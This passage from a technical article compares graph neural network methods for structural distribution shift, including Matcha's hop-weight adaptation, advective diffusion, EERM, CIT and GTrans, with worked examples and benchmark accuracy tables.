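$$a:\ -1.5\cdot\tfrac13 + 4.5\cdot\tfrac13 = 1, \qquad b:\ -1.5\cdot 1 + 4.5\cdot\tfrac59 = 1.$$

A drawback of these weights is that they triple any feature value that all six nodes share, including noise. Using only each node's own feature and ignoring the edges would also restore the outputs, without tripling shared values.

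Matcha has to find such weights without labels. It works with networks like GPRGNN, whose representations are $Z = \sum_k \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H$, where $H$ comes from processing each node's features separately. In each round, a classifier method predicts soft labels $p_{ic}$, the probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$. Matcha then changes only the hop weights $\gamma_k$, by one gradient step that reduces the prediction-informed clustering (PIC) loss:

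$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_c p_{ic}\,\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of node $i$, $\mu_c$ is the centre of predicted class $c$, and $\mu$ is the centre of all nodes. The loss is the share of the total variation that lies within classes. Multiplying all representations by a constant does not change the loss, whereas the entropy loss that Tent uses can fall simply because the representations grow.

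For the six nodes on the ring, with correct class predictions, the PIC loss is 0.242, 0.062 and 0.140 at one, two and three hops. These values equal the squared errors left after refitting the weight on the ring earlier. In this example, the PIC loss therefore measures the part of the error that no new classifier weight can remove.

*Matcha* compares its method with T3A and Tent on block models and on four datasets. The Cora and product graphs combine real features with artificial edges, and their homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2 between training and test. For the Twitch and arXiv test graphs, *Matcha* deletes some of the edges that connect nodes of the same class.

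| Accuracy (%) | No adaptation | T3A | Tent | Hop weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block model, $h$ from 0.8 to 0.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 89.7 |
| Block model, $h$ from 0.2 to 0.8 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Block model, degree from 10 to 2 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| Cora, artificial edges | 65.7 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
| Products, artificial edges | 37.8 | 47.6 | 29.1 | 69.8 |
| Twitch | 56.2 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 56.8 |
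| arXiv | 41.1 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 41.7 |

The correction produces large gains when the change in homophily is large and artificial, but only about half a point on Twitch and arXiv, whose original edges are real. In an ablation on the product graph, training the feature-processing part instead of the hop weights hardly improved accuracy. Training both raised accuracy at first and then lowered it even as the PIC loss fell, so a low PIC loss does not guarantee accurate predictions.

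### When the classifier is the problem

The proof that a new boundary cannot help assumes two equal classes and a test homophily above 0.5, so it does not cover the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in Matcha's main experiment. In the same block model with 20 neighbours, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a neighbour weight of 12, a frozen classifier would classify only 1.5% of nodes correctly at $h = 0.2$. Reversing its sign would raise this to 98.5%, close to the original 99.8%. Almost all of the loss in this model comes from the classifier, because the classes are still well separated and have only swapped sides of the boundary.

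No method without labels can detect from the representations alone that two classes have swapped names. The PIC loss stays the same after the swap, so Matcha would leave the wrong predictions in place. The network in the experiment avoided this problem because it also used the nodes' own features and started at 74% accuracy, so most of its estimated labels were right.

Hsu and colleagues found Matcha much less reliable when they tested it with GPRGNN. On seven of eight particle tests, all three combinations of Matcha with a classifier method scored below the unadapted network. On Chinese papers, after training on US papers, T3A raised accuracy from 26% to 41%, but adding Matcha lowered it to 22%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Hsu and colleagues attribute the poor results to label shift, which can easily degrade the node representations that the PIC loss relies on. Matcha can also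 work very well on real graphs. When they trained on the citation network ACM and tested on another, DBLP, Matcha with Tent reached 78.6%, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network and 74.6% for the best version of TSA. A rival team ran these tests, so differences in tuning may explain part of Matcha's poor scores.

When classes are unequal, classifier-only methods can recover part of the loss caused by structural shift, because a change in edges can move the class averages by different amounts and a new boundary can partly correct for this. In Hsu and colleagues' synthetic test with three unequal classes, Tent recovered 16 of the lost points, even though only the neighbour classes had changed. The claim that structural shift defeats classifier-only methods is therefore too broad, as it describes a loss of homophily or degree in a balanced two-class model.

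### Adding connections that do not depend on the edges

An architecture can also reduce the effect of changed edges by passing information along other connections. The advective diffusion model of Wu and colleagues does this with

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = (C + \beta V - I)\,Z.$$

$V$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. The model computes $C$, an attention matrix over all pairs of nodes, from the node features, so $C$ stays the same when only the edges change. The multiplier $\beta$ sets the weight of the observed edges.

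For the six nodes, suppose the attention averages over each node's own class, and take the single step $(C + \beta V)x$ with $\beta = 0.5$. On the triangles, the output is 1.5 for all nodes of the first class. On the ring, it is still 1.5 at $b$ but falls to 1 at $a$, a loss of one third. Without attention, the output at $a$ would fall to zero, because its two neighbours cancel out. Attention helps here only because the features reveal the classes, and therefore which nodes $C$ should average.

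Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that, as stated, lets the model reduce the change in outputs to any polynomial order in $\lVert E\rVert$. But with $C$ fixed and $\beta$ positive, Duhamel's formula gives an effect proportional to small changes in the edges, unless the contributions cancel, so the theorem cannot mean that a trained model responds quadratically to every small change. Local diffusion already has a linear rate, so the model gains no advantage over it from this one. The attention term can even make the outputs grow. In the six-node example, both $C$ and $V$ preserve the class feature on the triangles, so the continuous model multiplies it by $e^{\beta T}$.

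The practical versions approximate the exact solution. One solves a system of linear equations. The other, for large graphs, applies $C + \beta V$ repeatedly and passes the result of every step to the final layer as a separate input. The final layer therefore learns a weight for each number of steps and can always use the node's own features, so attention may not be the only source of this version's gains.

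| | Advective diffusion, large-graph version | Best other model | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv accuracy, 2018 papers | 53.4% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| arXiv accuracy, 2020 papers | 49.6% | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Twitch ROC-AUC, average | 62.5% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| Gene expression error, average | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.31 |

Apart from the advective model, the most accurate model on the arXiv graph was GRAND, a local diffusion model of the type that is fragile according to the exponential bound. DIFFormer, an earlier model that also uses attention between all pairs of nodes, had the lowest accuracy on the 2020 papers, 44.3%. The advective model was more accurate than GCN throughout, but its accuracy fell about as much from 2018 to 2020, by 3.8 points compared with 3.7 for GCN. Both test years are well after the training period, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy either model had already lost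 by 2018. On the gene-expression task, the advective model can do best with $\beta = 0$, so its advantage there does not depend on better use of the observed edges.

### Changing what the model learns from

If the test graph is unavailable during training, one can train a model on artificial variations of the training graph. Structure extrapolation creates graphs outside the observed range, for example by joining parts of training graphs into larger ones. EERM instead tries to generate altered versions of the training graph on which the model's loss differs strongly. Training on such variations changes only $W$ in the linear expression.

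Suppose an augmentation method for the six nodes produced the ring exactly, and training used both the triangles and the ring. With one hop, the best shared weight is 1.11, which lowers the squared error on the ring from 0.296 to 0.270. A weight fitted on the ring alone would lower it to 0.242. With three hops, the best shared weight is 1.17, which lowers the error from 0.560 to 0.501, while a weight fitted on the ring alone would lower it to 0.140. Even training on the exact test graph helps little here, because one weight has to suit both graphs. A more flexible network could learn to tell the two graphs apart, but only if they differ in something it can detect.

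Cluster Information Transfer (CIT), which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2023, alters node representations instead of edges. It groups nodes into clusters and, during training, moves some nodes to another cluster while keeping their labels. To move a node, CIT subtracts the old cluster's mean from the node's representation, rescales the result from the old cluster's spread to the new one's, and adds the new mean. For example, a value of 3 in a cluster with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 becomes 7 in a cluster with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. This should teach the network to ignore which cluster a node belongs to.

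CIT works only if a node's cluster is irrelevant to its label. In the six-node training graph, each triangle is both a cluster and a class. Moving $a$ to the other triangle changes its value from 1 to −1 but keeps its old label, so the model would learn the wrong rule. Homophilous citation graphs may have a milder form of this problem, because papers in the same field tend to form communities.

### Comparisons by other teams

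Wang and colleagues compared EERM, CIT and GTrans with ordinary training (ERM) on the GOOD benchmark. GTrans leaves the trained model unchanged and edits the features and edges of the test graph. It seeks edits that keep node representations similar after random edge deletion but different from those produced with shuffled features. The comparison also includes Mixup, a general technique that trains on blends of different nodes. The averages cover eight splits of Cora, CBAS and WebKB.

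| Accuracy (%) | ERM | EERM | GTrans | CIT | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Cora by degree, covariate | 55.3 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 56.8 |
| GAT, Cora by degree, concept | 61.4 | 48.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| GCN, Cora by degree, covariate | 55.8 | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| GCN, Cora by degree, concept | 60.2 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| GAT, average of eight splits | 55.2 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
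| GCN, average of eight splits | 56.2 | 48.3 | 53.5 | 56.4 | 54.2 |

GTrans scores below ERM in all 16 combinations of split and network, EERM does so in 12, and CIT does so in 10. Mixup, which was not designed for changed edges, beats ERM on all four degree splits by 1.5 to 3.4 points. This suggests that ordinary overfitting accounts for part of the performance loss on these splits.

Several features of the comparison limit what it shows about the three methods. Wang and colleagues compared them with their own alignment methods, CIA and CIA-LRA, which they may have tuned more carefully. EERM ran out of memory on Cora with GCN, so its four scores there come from the GOOD benchmark paper. EERM, GTrans and CIT all ran out of memory on the arXiv graph, so their results cover only small graphs. On WebKB, the standard deviation between runs reaches 15 points, so small differences there mean little.

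The splits also test different shifts. The splits of CBAS by colour and Cora by words provide little evidence about whether a method can handle new edges, and EERM's largest loss, from 78.6% to 40.5%, occurred on CBAS. The degree splits are more relevant, but they change the number of neighbours, whereas CIT targets differences between clusters.

Other teams' results for GTrans depend on the type of graph. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy from 61% to 72% on the synthetic graphs with the larger neighbour shift, but it did not improve accuracy on Chinese papers after training on US papers. In *Matcha*'s tests, it raised accuracy by 3 points on Cora with artificial edges and by 0.2 points on arXiv. These teams were promoting competing methods, but they all found that GTrans did little for the real citation graphs they tested.

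The methods also differ in the information they receive, so their scores are not directly comparable:

| Method | What it changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| StruRW, Pair-Align | Edge weights during training | Labelled training graph and unlabelled test graph together |
| TSA | Edge weights, neighbour weights and classifier | Trained model, unlabelled test graph, table of neighbour shares |
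| Matcha | Hop weights, usually also the classifier | Trained model with hop weights, unlabelled test graph |
| GTrans | Features and edges of the test graph | Trained model, unlabelled test graph |
| Advective diffusion | Architecture | Labelled training data |
| EERM, CIT | Training | Labelled training graph |

TSA and Matcha use the test graph, so they can adapt to the shift that actually occurred, while EERM and CIT are trained to handle possible shifts without it. If TSA or Matcha outperforms EERM, the reason may be this extra information rather than a better account of why accuracy fell.
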